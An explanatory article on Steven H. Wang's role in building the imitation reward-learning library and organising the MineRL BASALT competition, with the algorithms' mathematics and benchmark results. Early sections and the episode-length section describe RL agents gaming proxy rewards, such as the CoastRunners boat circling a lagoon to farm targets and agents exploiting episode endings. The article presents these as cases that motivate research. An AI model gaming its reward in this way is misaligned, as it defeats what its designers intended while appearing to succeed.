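# Steven H. Wang's work on reward-learning tools: the imitation library and the MineRL BASALT competition

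## Steven H. Wang's role at CHAI and the problem the tools address

Steven H. Wang was a research engineer at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2018 to 2021, according to CHAI's *Our People* page. In those years he worked on two joint projects, both addressing the problem that people often know what they want from a machine but can't write it down as a formula. He was the main developer of the first version of *imitation*, a free Python library of algorithms that learn from people how to behave or what to aim for. He also helped to organise MineRL BASALT, a 2021 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Contestants trained agents to do things in the video game Minecraft, such as building a house in the style of the surrounding village, and the organisers gave them no score to maximise.

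### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent sees a situation $x$, takes an action $a$, sees the next situation, and so on. A *reward function* $r(x,a)$ gives a number to each thing the agent does, and a *policy* $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward, on average, comes out as large as possible:

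$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(x_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Nothing in this expression refers to what the designer had in mind. Where the intention and $r$ part ways, training goes with $r$.

The usual illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would understand the goal as finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the points would reflect the race well enough. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats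 and going the wrong way along the track.

The learning algorithm did its job. Suppose every target gives the same reward and a full race goes past $N$ of them. Then circling beats racing as soon as the boat has time for more than $N/3$ circles, and a good optimiser ought to circle. DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to reward shaping, which means giving the agent small rewards on the way to the goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the added reward is the change in some quantity (say, distance covered along the course) between the agent's last situation and the present one. With that kind of reward, a closed loop adds up to zero, discounting aside, but the targets in the lagoon gave the boat more reward on every lap.

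Somebody could patch this particular score, but that helps less with tasks where nobody can list the loopholes in advance. In *imitation*, the paper that presents the library, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) think many real-world tasks are like this. They also point out that sometimes the right reward is easy to write, such as one point for winning a game, but comes so rarely that an agent starting from nothing can't learn from it efficiently. Demonstrations help there too, since they give the agent a decent policy to start from.

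Human data can replace a hand-written reward in two main ways. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to act as an expert does in recorded demonstrations. *Reward learning* infers a reward function from human data, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that function. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a paper on testing such algorithms, makes the same distinction between inferring a policy and inferring a reward.

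The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning* (BC). Take a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the actions a demonstrator took in them, and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ until those actions are as probable as possible. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big]$$

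which training makes as large as it can. This is ordinary supervised learning. The situation is the input and the expert's action is the label, much as in training a classifier on labelled photographs, and the agent never tries anything out for itself. On CoastRunners it would probably have worked. Clark and Amodei note that nearly all people would try to complete the course, so an agent that copies them would do so as well.

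Chen and colleagues point out that imitation often needs a large set of demonstrations to cover the situations an agent may meet, and that experts' time is expensive. With a learned reward function, an agent can practise in situations the expert never demonstrated. But the learned reward is still a proxy, and a policy trained hard enough on it may find a way to score highly without doing the intended task. Clark and Amodei raised a similar concern in 2016, that a neural network extrapolating reward functions from similar games might give high reward to situations that match no sensible goal. Neither imitation nor reward learning eliminates the original problem, and finding out which works better on which tasks requires experiments with reliable implementations of the algorithms.

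### Who built what

CHAI (2019) announced the library in a two-sentence post on 5 July 2019. CHAI credited Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer with an extensible, benchmarked implementation of the imitation algorithms commonly used at the centre, notably GAIL and AIRL, which train a policy against a classifier. Gleave and Toyer were PhD students at CHAI at the time.

In the contribution statement of the 2022 paper, which is the most exact account of who did what, Gleave and colleagues call Wang "the primary developer of the original, TensorFlow codebase". TensorFlow is a software framework for building neural networks. Scott Emmons led the library's later move to a rival framework, PyTorch, with help from Toyer, who had also written the first versions of several algorithms. Gleave managed the project and reviewed code. Erik Jenner added the first implementation of preference comparison, which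 learns a reward from people's choices between clips of behaviour. Mohammad Taufeeque ran the benchmarks, Juan Rocamonde edited the manuscript and added type checking, and Nora Belrose worked on documentation and new algorithmic features. Stuart Russell, who directs CHAI, gave research advice.

PyPI's *Imitation Learning Baseline Implementations* page for version 0.3.2 shows an older citation, dated 2020, that lists Wang, Toyer, Gleave and Emmons, in that order. The 2022 paper lists ten authors, with Gleave first and Wang fifth.

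Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source software, attributes 258 of *imitation*'s 657 commits (saved sets of changes) to Wang, or 39 percent. Gleave follows with 166, and thirty-three other people made the rest. An earlier Ecosyste.ms snapshot lists 604 commits, and its figure for how concentrated they are works out to the same 258 for the busiest contributor, presumably Wang. If so, other people made all of the next 53.

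These numbers fit the contribution statement, but they are a poor measure of who did how much. A commit may correct a typo or add a whole algorithm, and some programmers commit more often than others. Reviewing and managing, both of which Gleave did, produce few commits. The tally also covers the project's entire history, including TensorFlow code that the move to PyTorch made obsolete. The contribution statement is incomplete too, with no line for Maximilian Ernestus, a co-author of the paper who ranks third in the tally with 50 commits.

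Less is recorded about Wang's role in BASALT. The contest proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), names Rohin Shah as lead organiser and lists Wang third of thirteen authors. Wang's biography in the proposal lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer sciences from Berkeley and an interest in robust machine learning and learning from human feedback. It also mentions earlier work on the open-source imitation algorithms and a pedestrian-tracking system for quadcopters.

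Wang no longer works at CHAI, and the centre's page listed Wang among its alumni in September 2026. According to that page, Wang received a master's degree in computer science from ETH Zurich in 2023 and became interested in AI safety after reading the career guide of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact. The 2022 library paper already lists ETH Zurich as Wang's affiliation. Before the engineering job, Wang was an intern at CHAI and worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on extensions to Inverse Reward Design, a method that treats a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than as a definitive statement of it. The BASALT proposal includes a passage on catastrophic risk from powerful agents with wrongly specified objectives, but the proposal is credited to thirteen people, so the passage is weak evidence of Wang's own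 views.

### Releases and upkeep

The repository dates from 8 December 2018, seven months before CHAI announced it. Numbered releases came later. The dates below come from Ecosyste.ms, and the details of each release's contents come from imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*.

| Version | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| v0.1.0 | May 2020 | Prototypes of four algorithms, among them BC, GAIL and AIRL |
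| v0.1.1 | September 2020 | Last TensorFlow release |
| v0.2.0 | March 2021 | First PyTorch release |
| v0.3.0 | July 2022 | Preference comparison, example notebooks, Windows support |
| v0.4.0 | July 2023 | Tutorials, benchmark results |
| v1.0.0 | October 2023 | First stable release, tuned settings, an eighth algorithm in trial form |
| v1.0.1 | January 2025 | Fix for a bug on machines with more than one processing device |

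Wang's account published the last TensorFlow release and the first PyTorch release. Gleave's account published v0.3.0 to v1.0.0, and Tom Tseng's published v1.0.1.

Gleave and colleagues report that by 2022 Stable Baselines3, the collection of reinforcement learning algorithms that *imitation* runs on, had dropped its own imitation code and was pointing users to the library. They describe the library's key use as an experimental baseline, the known method against which researchers measure a new one. Implementation matters here because small details can change the performance of these algorithms a lot, so a researcher who compares a new method with a sloppy version of an old one may report progress that isn't there.

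Development has since slowed almost to a stop. Gleave and colleagues counted 103 approved pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in the six months before their paper. In the year to the end of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded three new pull requests and no merged ones. Users opened nine issues in that year, one of which was closed. Nobody had pushed code since 7 January 2025, the day of the v1.0.1 release.

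People were still finding the library, however. Its GitHub stars, which work roughly like bookmarks, rose from 1,443 in Ecosyste.ms data from March 2025 to 1,576 by the end of August. Ecosyste.ms also lists about 3,900 downloads a month from Python's package index, but this is a loose measure because automated systems make many downloads. A long period without changes has one benefit for a baseline, since results stay comparable when the code stays the same. But the frameworks underneath keep changing. In 2022, Gleave and colleagues criticized older libraries for being unmaintained and running on outdated frameworks, and without new maintainers, *imitation* is heading for the same problems.

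### Wang's other research

HumanCompatibleAI's *seals User Guide* (2020) describes a companion project by Gleave, Pedro Freire, Wang and Toyer, a set of simulated environments for testing algorithms that learn from human data. Some are small diagnostic tasks that each test one ability. Others are familiar benchmarks with accidental, easily overlooked hints about the reward removed. For example, if an episode ends whenever a simulated robot falls over, the learner can infer a good deal about what counts as success from the episode's length, and the algorithm may seem more capable than it is. The library's 2022 benchmarks use the seals versions of five standard locomotion tasks.

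Wang is also eighth of twelve authors on the study by Chen and colleagues, which asked whether imitation from camera images improves if the network first learns a useful summary of the images, a step called representation learning. The team tried five such methods on ten tasks from three benchmark suites. On average, the methods beat plain behavioural cloning, but so did image augmentation, a much simpler technique that trains on randomly altered copies of the images. On one task, making a simulated cheetah run, plain cloning scored 617, cloning with augmentation 690, and the best of the five methods, used for pretraining, 687. Two of the five scored below 500. Without the well-tuned baseline, the 687 would have looked like a success for representation learning, a lesson close to the one behind the library.

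The quadcopter work goes back to Wang's undergraduate years, with Anca Dragan and Jaime Fisac. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a small drone fly around a walking person. Wang is fifth of the seven authors, and GitHub has the prediction code among the pinned projects on Wang's profile. The drone assumes that the person is pursuing some reward function, for instance getting to a known spot by the shortest path, and gives each possible step $u$ from position $x$ the probability

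$$P(u \mid x; \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';\theta)}}$$

Here $Q$ measures how good the step is for reaching the goal, and $\theta$ is the parameters of the assumed reward, in this case the goal's location. At $\beta = 0$ the person walks at random, and at large $\beta$ the person almost always takes the best step. Fisac and colleagues read $\beta$ as a measure of how far the drone should trust its own model, whereas researchers usually read it as a measure of how rational the person is. After each observed step, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten candidate values of $\beta$. If the person swerves around a coffee spill that is missing from the model, the steps look like poor ones, so low values of $\beta$ become more likely, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone keeps farther away. In the demonstration,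 it accepted only plans with at most a 1 percent predicted chance of collision.

The CoastRunners problem also arises when a reward function is used to model a person. A reward function that someone wrote down or learned can fit the person well and then suddenly stop fitting, and the drone can detect when this happens. Roboticists still build on this work; *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) cites the 2018 paper.

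After CHAI, Wang moved to legal text. *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for testing how well language models read merger agreements, the contracts by which one company buys another. Wang is the first author and is listed as affiliated with ETH Zurich. The dataset has about 39,000 question-and-answer examples from 152 agreements. Law students and experienced lawyers spent more than 10,000 hours labeling them, which the team values at over $5 million in legal fees. The best model at the time scored 57.8 percent on a measure that balances false alarms against missed answers, compared with 16.8 percent for random guessing. It did worst on the clauses that lawyers also find hardest. *LegalBench* (2023), a larger collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, includes tasks adapted from MAUD.

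## How the imitation library learns from people, and how well it scores

The 2022 version of *imitation* contains seven algorithms. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) produce a policy. Three others infer a reward function from demonstrations: Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL), a simple baseline that estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each situation, and an older method for problems small enough to write out as a table. The seventh is preference comparison.

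No rival package had that range. Gleave and colleagues compared the library with six others, each of which had between one and four algorithms. Two of the six, the programs released with the original GAIL and AIRL papers, had gone more than four years without an update. Automated tests covered 98 percent of *imitation*'s code, and the team rated it equal or better on every measure. But the measures concern breadth, upkeep and code quality, so they don't show whether one package's GAIL learns better than another's. Gleave and colleagues regard APReL, one of the stronger competitors, as complementary because it specialises in learning preferences over a small set of features.

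Behavioural cloning learns only from the recordings, so a small error can carry the agent into a situation they don't cover. Its next action there is close to a guess, and the errors accumulate. DAgger, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the policy reaches, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. GAIL needs nothing from the expert beyond the initial recordings, but it takes a great deal of trial and error.

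### The loop behind GAIL and AIRL

In the library, GAIL and AIRL are extensions of the same piece of code, AdversarialTrainer, and differ only in the classifier, which the literature calls a discriminator. According to the documentation of *imitation*, a round of training goes like this:

1. The policy acts in the simulated environment for a set number of steps. The current classifier supplies the reward for each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it.
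2. The library saves a sample of what the policy did. By default it keeps only the latest batch, so the classifier faces the current policy and not its predecessors.
3. The classifier receives one policy sample for every expert sample and adjusts its weights to tell them apart. By default it makes two such updates per round.
4. The updated classifier gives different rewards, and the next round starts. Training stops when another round would exceed the budget of steps.

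Let $D$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a sample came from the expert. Suppose an action in a given situation makes up a share $p_E$ of the expert's behaviour and $p_\pi$ of the policy's. With equal numbers of expert and policy samples, the best possible classifier outputs $D = p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$. This equals one half exactly when the policy takes that action in that situation as often as the expert does.

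To get from $D$ to a reward, GAIL needs one more step, and the source code of *imitation* includes the derivation. In the original GAIL paper $D=1$ means the policy, and the policy tries to make $\log D$ small. In the library $D=1$ means the expert, so the cost becomes $\log(1-D)$, and a change of sign turns the cost into a reward. The network's raw output is the logit $L$, with $D = \operatorname{sigmoid}(L) = 1/(1+e^{-L})$. Since $1-\operatorname{sigmoid}(L)=\operatorname{sigmoid}(-L)$,

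$$R = -\log(1-D) = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-L) = \log(1+e^{L})$$

A sample with $L=2$, which the classifier rates as 0.88 likely to be the expert's, gets a reward of 2.13. A sample with $L=-2$ gets 0.13. When $L=0$ and $D=0.5$, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, per step. The reward can approach zero but is never negative.

The formula also explains why GAIL doesn't produce a useful reward function. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that if training goes perfectly, $D$ ends at 0.5 for both the policy's behaviour and the expert's. Every step then gets the same reward of 0.69, so a new agent can't learn the task from it.

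### What AIRL changes

AIRL builds the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier. A network outputs a reward $r$ for action $a$ in situation $x$, and the code in *imitation* computes

$$D = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+\pi(a\mid x)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} D = r-\log \pi(a\mid x)$$

If $r=1$ and the policy chooses an action half the time, the logit is $1-\log 0.5 = 1.69$ and $D$ is about 0.85. With the same $r$, $D$ would be higher for an action the policy chooses less often, because that action is less likely to have come from the policy than from the expert.

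When the policy matches the expert and the classifier can no longer tell them apart, $D=0.5$. Then $e^r=\pi(a\mid x)$, so $r=\log\pi(a\mid x)$. Unlike GAIL's constant reward, this reward still ranks actions. An action the policy takes half the time gets $-0.69$, and one it takes 5 percent of the time gets $-3.0$.

The formula only works if the policy is stochastic, meaning that it spreads probability over several actions. If a policy always took the same action in a given situation, $\log\pi$ would be minus infinity for every other action, possibly including the expert's. The library stops with an error if the learner's policy is of the wrong type. imitation's documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* says that the expert must be stochastic too, but the code checks only the learner.

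During training, the library uses $r$ itself as the policy's reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) instead describes AIRL's reward as $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $r-\log\pi(a\mid x)$ and so gives extra reward for actions the policy rarely takes. Two programs called AIRL can therefore train on different rewards.

The reward that comes back afterwards is different again. AIRL usually splits its network into two parts:

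$$f(x,a,x') = g(x,a)+\gamma h(x')-h(x)$$

Here $x'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. The $h$ terms are potential-based shaping, so they don't change which policy is best. After training, the library removes them and returns $g$. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that $g$ is useful because AIRL can identify the true reward up to an added constant if both that reward and $g$ depend only on the situation. In the original AIRL paper, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), learned rewards still worked after changes to the environment.

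Learning this way takes a lot of training, even on easy tasks. The library's worked example trains AIRL to balance a pole on a cart, one of the easiest tasks of its kind, using 60 expert episodes. It runs for only 20,000 steps to keep the demonstration short. According to a comment in the code, matching the expert takes two million.

### Learning from choices between clips

Preference comparison needs no demonstrations. The library cuts pairs of equally long fragments out of recorded behaviour, a person picks the better one of each pair, and a network learns rewards that make those picks probable. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two fragments, the code in *imitation* puts the probability that the person prefers the first at

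$$P = 0.5\,\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+e^{R_2-R_1}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed share of answers that are coin flips, zero by default. This is the same exponential rule that the drone project used for a pedestrian's steps, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. For $R_1=3$ and $R_2=1$, the formula gives 0.88 with $\varepsilon=0$ and 0.84 with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The difference grows when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the network puts the first fragment 20 points ahead and the person clicks on the second. With $\varepsilon=0$, the model gives that answer a probability of about two in a billion, and the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no answer can have a probability below 0.05, so the penalty is at most 3, and one mistaken click can't change the reward function nearly as much.

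A harder problem is that people can only compare what the agent has already done. Freire and colleagues tested preference comparison on a task where the agent gets a reward only after ten correct two-way choices in a row, which happens about once in a thousand attempts with random play. Preference comparison did worse than methods that learn from demonstrations, even though the comparisons came from the true reward and contained no human error. Results improved when the agent acted randomly 10 percent of the time while gathering clips, and this gave the most stable results of the three fixes they tried. The library has a similar option, off by default, that takes a chosen share of the clips from partly random behaviour.

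### Why the library refuses episodes that end early

Many standard tasks end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. In the usual version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls or enters another bad state. GAIL's reward is positive at every step, so a robot that stays up longer collects more reward, however the classifier rates its movement.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do from that alone. They fixed the output of an untrained classifier at 0.5, so that every step on Hopper earned the same reward, and gave the agent no demonstrations. It scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which had demonstrations to learn from. A researcher who saw only the score might well have concluded that the agent had learned something from the expert.

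The same bias does harm on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary situations and a goal. The expert goes from the first situation to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes from the first to the second, then returns to the first before following the expert's route. The best classifier for separating the two gives $D=1/2$ for the step from first to second, $2/3$ for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back. GAIL's rewards for these steps are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms, but the conclusion is the same.) With a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The agent earns more by circling, as the CoastRunners boat did, although here nobody wrote the reward by hand.

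Some implementations instead use $\log D$ as the reward, which is never positive, so the agent is biased towards ending the episode as soon as it can. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the poor policy's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. Freire and colleagues found both biases using two toy tasks, one with a reward of $+1$ per step and the other with $-1$. The library's GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second, while the GAIL in another codebase did the reverse.

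Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, which most implementations assume is zero. According to the *imitation* documentation, this removes the bias, but the ending still leaks information about the goal, and every algorithm can now exploit it equally well. On CartPole and MountainCar, two small standard tasks, an algorithm can solve the task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative.

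By default, the library raises an error if GAIL, AIRL or preference comparison is given episodes of different lengths. Behavioural cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single steps and cannot use an episode's length. Users can switch the check off, which the documentation says may be reasonable when they are studying the bias from episode length itself, checking that the code still runs, or working on a task where the ending condition is trivial compared with the goal. An example of such a task is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. In this last case, the documentation asks researchers to disclose prominently that episode length leaks information about the reward.

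### The benchmark scores

In the five seals tasks of the library's own benchmarks, all episodes have the same length. Each task has a true reward function that the learner never sees and the testers use for scoring (BASALT's tasks had none, so its organisers relied on human judges). Gleave and colleagues trained each algorithm five times per task in 2022, with different random seeds, and recorded about 50 episodes from each run. The average total rewards were:

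| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| Expert | 2408 | 3465 | 2631 | 298 | 2673 |
| GAIL | 2126 | 3010 | 2671 | 294 | 2643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3444 | 2675 | 276 | 722 |
| BC | 1953 | 3446 | 2243 | 283 | 2512 |
| DAgger | 2321 | 4172 | 442 | 289 | 2669 |

All of these results are close to the expert's except those for AIRL on Ant and Walker and DAgger on Hopper. Gleave and colleagues note that the original papers had not tested AIRL on Walker or DAgger on Hopper, so the methods may do badly there. The AIRL paper reported good results on Ant, but it used a custom version of the task.

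A later benchmark makes that explanation less convincing for two of the three. imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, part of the library's documentation, covers ten runs per task on a newer version of the environments. It rescales each score so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{expert score}-\text{random score}}$$

| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker | Mean |
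|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 0.957 | 1.017 | 1.011 | 0.988 | 1.002 | 0.995 |
| GAIL | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.845 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| BC | 0.844 | 0.923 | 1.003 | 0.935 | 0.956 | 0.932 |
| AIRL | 0.981 | 0.627 | 0.921 | 0.970 | 0.461 | 0.792 |

AIRL now nearly matches the expert on Ant, and DAgger matches it on Hopper, so each method can do well on the task where it previously struggled. It is hard to tell whether better settings or the new environments made the difference. Raw scores don't help because the scale has changed. Behavioral cloning (BC) scored 2,243 on the old Hopper, somewhat below the expert, and 204 on the new one, matching the expert. On the 0-to-1 scale, the 2022 results average about 0.95 for GAIL, 0.92 for BC, 0.86 for DAgger and 0.66 for AIRL.

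AIRL is still the least consistent algorithm. Its normalised score on Half Cheetah has a standard deviation of 0.41 across the ten runs, so some runs went well and others failed badly. The average over the middle half of all its runs is 0.918, far above the plain mean of 0.792. The confidence intervals printed beside these middle-half averages are hard to trust, because GAIL's average of 0.957 falls below its own interval of 0.965 to 0.970.

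DAgger came first, but the expert in these tests is a program that can answer any number of questions for free, which a human expert would not do.

### Does GAIL beat plain copying?

GAIL's lead over behavioural cloning in the later benchmark is only 0.007, which is surprisingly small for a method that needs a classifier, a reinforcement learner and long training in a simulator. GAIL's reputation comes partly from how researchers used to prepare the data. Kostrikov and colleagues, following the original GAIL paper, kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder, and they say that cloning is competitive when demonstrations are complete. Arulkumaran and Lillrank object that in practice recording a demonstration is the expensive part, so nobody would throw away most of it. They gave six newly implemented methods equal tuning budgets and found that GAIL was consistently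 good and that cloning was a strong baseline once data was plentiful. The near-tie in the library's benchmark fits that finding, and probably means that the benchmark had enough demonstrations for cloning to work.

Cloning, GAIL and AIRL all score poorly with very little data. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave each method a single expert trajectory on four similar tasks and ran it five times. On a scale where an expert scores around 100, cloning averaged 4.6, AIRL 2.8 and GAIL 1.9, while their own method reached 99 and several other recent methods passed 80. GAIL was at a disadvantage because the test allowed only a million steps of practice, and Kostrikov and colleagues reported that it can need up to 25 million on such tasks, but the newer methods had the same limit. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*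 (2025) also reports a wide gap on four tasks, where cloning scored between 0.04 and 0.23 and a newer adversarial method scored between 0.88 and 1.72. For a researcher in 2026, beating the library's GAIL or AIRL with only a few demonstrations is no longer much of an achievement.

More data doesn't always improve cloning's results either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tests cloning on a table-top game in which players push a ball around with pegs. An agent trained on 80,000 steps of human play showed a familiar weakness of cloning. When a collision knocked its peg somewhere the demonstrations never went, it hadn't learned how to get back, and the peg drifted to the wall. In a separate test with synthetic demonstrations, increasing the data from 80,000 steps to 5 million made the agent a visibly better imitator, with more ball contact and quicker reactions, but its results stayed flat, slightly below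 the expert's. It isn't yet clear why, or how much the opponent contributed.

GAIL also has trouble with complicated bodies. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot on 12 motion-capture clips, using either GAIL or a hand-written reward for staying close to the recording at every moment, with five runs per clip for each method. GAIL ended with about half the return and a median error in joint positions about 1.8 times as large. The comparison favours the hand-written reward because it scores nearly the same thing as the error measures. But when the goal is to reproduce a particular movement, people can write that goal as a formula, so a learned reward has little to offer. Al-Hafez and colleagues include GAIL in their own library mainly as a baseline and as a starting point for hybrids that add a task reward to the classifier's.

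## How the BASALT 2021 competition was designed and judged

Rohin Shah created BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) out of frustration with the lack of good benchmarks for algorithms that learn preferences. The organisers wanted tasks for which nobody has a true reward function, unlike those in the imitation library's benchmarks. The contest ran on MineRL, a toolkit that lets programs play Minecraft. It opened on 7 July 2021, with submissions due on 15 October and $11,000 in main prizes. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) lists Wang among seven members of the centre who were helping.

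### The organisers' argument

In the contest proposal, Shah and colleagues argue that the problem with reward functions lies in how agents use them. Agents are trained to treat the function as definitive in every situation, including ones its author never considered. As in Inverse Reward Design, they would rather treat it as evidence that may be incomplete or wrong, and that can be combined with other evidence such as demonstrations or comparisons. They call this family of methods learning from human feedback (LfHF). "Feedback" means any information about the designer's intent, including a demonstration recorded before the agent exists.

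The organisers expected one benefit to be agents for tasks that are hard to specify precisely. For example, no formula captures whether a summary is good, because that depends on which details matter in the particular article. Researchers had still trained good summarisers in 2020 by combining imitation with human comparisons of summaries. In the proposal's more futuristic example, Alice tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that she then couldn't pay her rent. A human assistant would check with her first. Nobody can list in advance every case in which an assistant should check, but an AI assistant could learn to check whenever a person in its place would.

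They also hoped to make AI easier to regulate. Legislators can't just require AI to be "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define those words precisely enough. They could instead require developers to train their systems to match what a "reasonable person" understands by those words. For instance, a law might make companies train recommender systems to promote content that people predict will improve the user's well-being. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues admit that people may reasonably disagree about such predictions, and that LfHF can only match one particular person's. This seems a bigger problem than a footnote suggests, because somebody would still have to decide whose judgements go into the training data.

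The last benefit was progress on value alignment, meaning agents that learn and pursue people's objectives. Replying to comments on *BASALT*, a post about the contest on the forum LessWrong, one of the organisers cautioned that better LfHF would help with alignment but not solve it.

In the proposal's brief discussion of misuse, Shah and colleagues saw no concrete, probable harm from promoting the research. But they called the techniques "omni-use", because feedback that teaches a language model to summarise could also teach it to write hate speech against a particular group. They expected the benefits to be much larger than the harms and didn't try to estimate either.

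### Why Minecraft, and which tasks

The organisers objected that the standard games and simulators researchers use to test these methods often reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that takes the wrong actions gets stuck or dies, so agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward, still tend to score well. Another of their examples is the untrained classifier that reached a third of the expert's score on Hopper. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, so the game reveals much less about which one the designer intends.

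The contest had four tasks, and entrants submitted a separate agent for each. The descriptions below draw on the proposal and MineRL's *General Information*, the documentation for the environments.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore from a plain and find a natural cave | Nothing useful for the search |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall in steep hills, then photograph it from a good spot | Water, 20 cobblestones, a pickaxe and a shovel |
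| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming villagers or buildings | 64 fences, 64 gates and food to lure animals |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's own style without damaging the village, then give a tour of it | Tools and materials for several types of village |

Every agent also carries a snowball, and throwing it ends the episode. In MakeWaterfall, the throw also counts as taking the photograph. The proposal lists two water buckets for this task, while the documentation lists only one, though one is enough for a large waterfall.

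A program that could read the game's memory could easily check parts of these tasks, such as whether two cows are inside a closed fence. It would be harder to write a check for "beautiful" or "in the style of the village", particularly as villages in plains, savannah, taiga and desert use different materials. Even FindCave, which looks simpler than the others, would need a rule for when a hole in the ground counts as a cave.

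The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a count of the items it carries, and the item in its hand. It can walk, jump, sneak, sprint, turn the camera, attack, and equip or use an item. The organisers supplied human demonstrations of each task, between 40 and 80 according to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest. Each recording stores the player's view and actions twenty times per second. Entrants could ignore the recordings and collect another form of feedback.

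### The agent that forgot the waterfall

The organisers also supplied a behavioural cloning baseline that used only the image as input. In MakeWaterfall, it learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but rarely made one.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to how seldom the demonstrators poured water. If a player empties the bucket once in a two-minute recording, at twenty actions per second, pouring is one action in 2,400. A policy that never pours could still match the player's actions 99.96 percent of the time. Behavioural cloning gives each step equal weight, so pouring has almost no influence on training even though the whole task depends on it.

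The baseline also had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone. AIcrowd points out that such an agent can't easily tell whether it made the waterfall in front of it or the waterfall was already there, and so whether to pour water or take the picture. The contest page suggests using networks with memory. It also suggests corrections, which directly target the rare action that cloning neglects: a person watches the agent's recordings and marks the moments when it stood in a good place and should have made a waterfall.

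### Almost anything goes

BASALT shared a website and community forum with a sister contest, MineRL Diamond, in which agents had to obtain a diamond. Diamond had a fixed reward of 1 point for the first log, 256 for the first iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond, with smaller steps in between. It used human demonstrations to speed up learning, while BASALT used demonstrations and other feedback in place of a reward.

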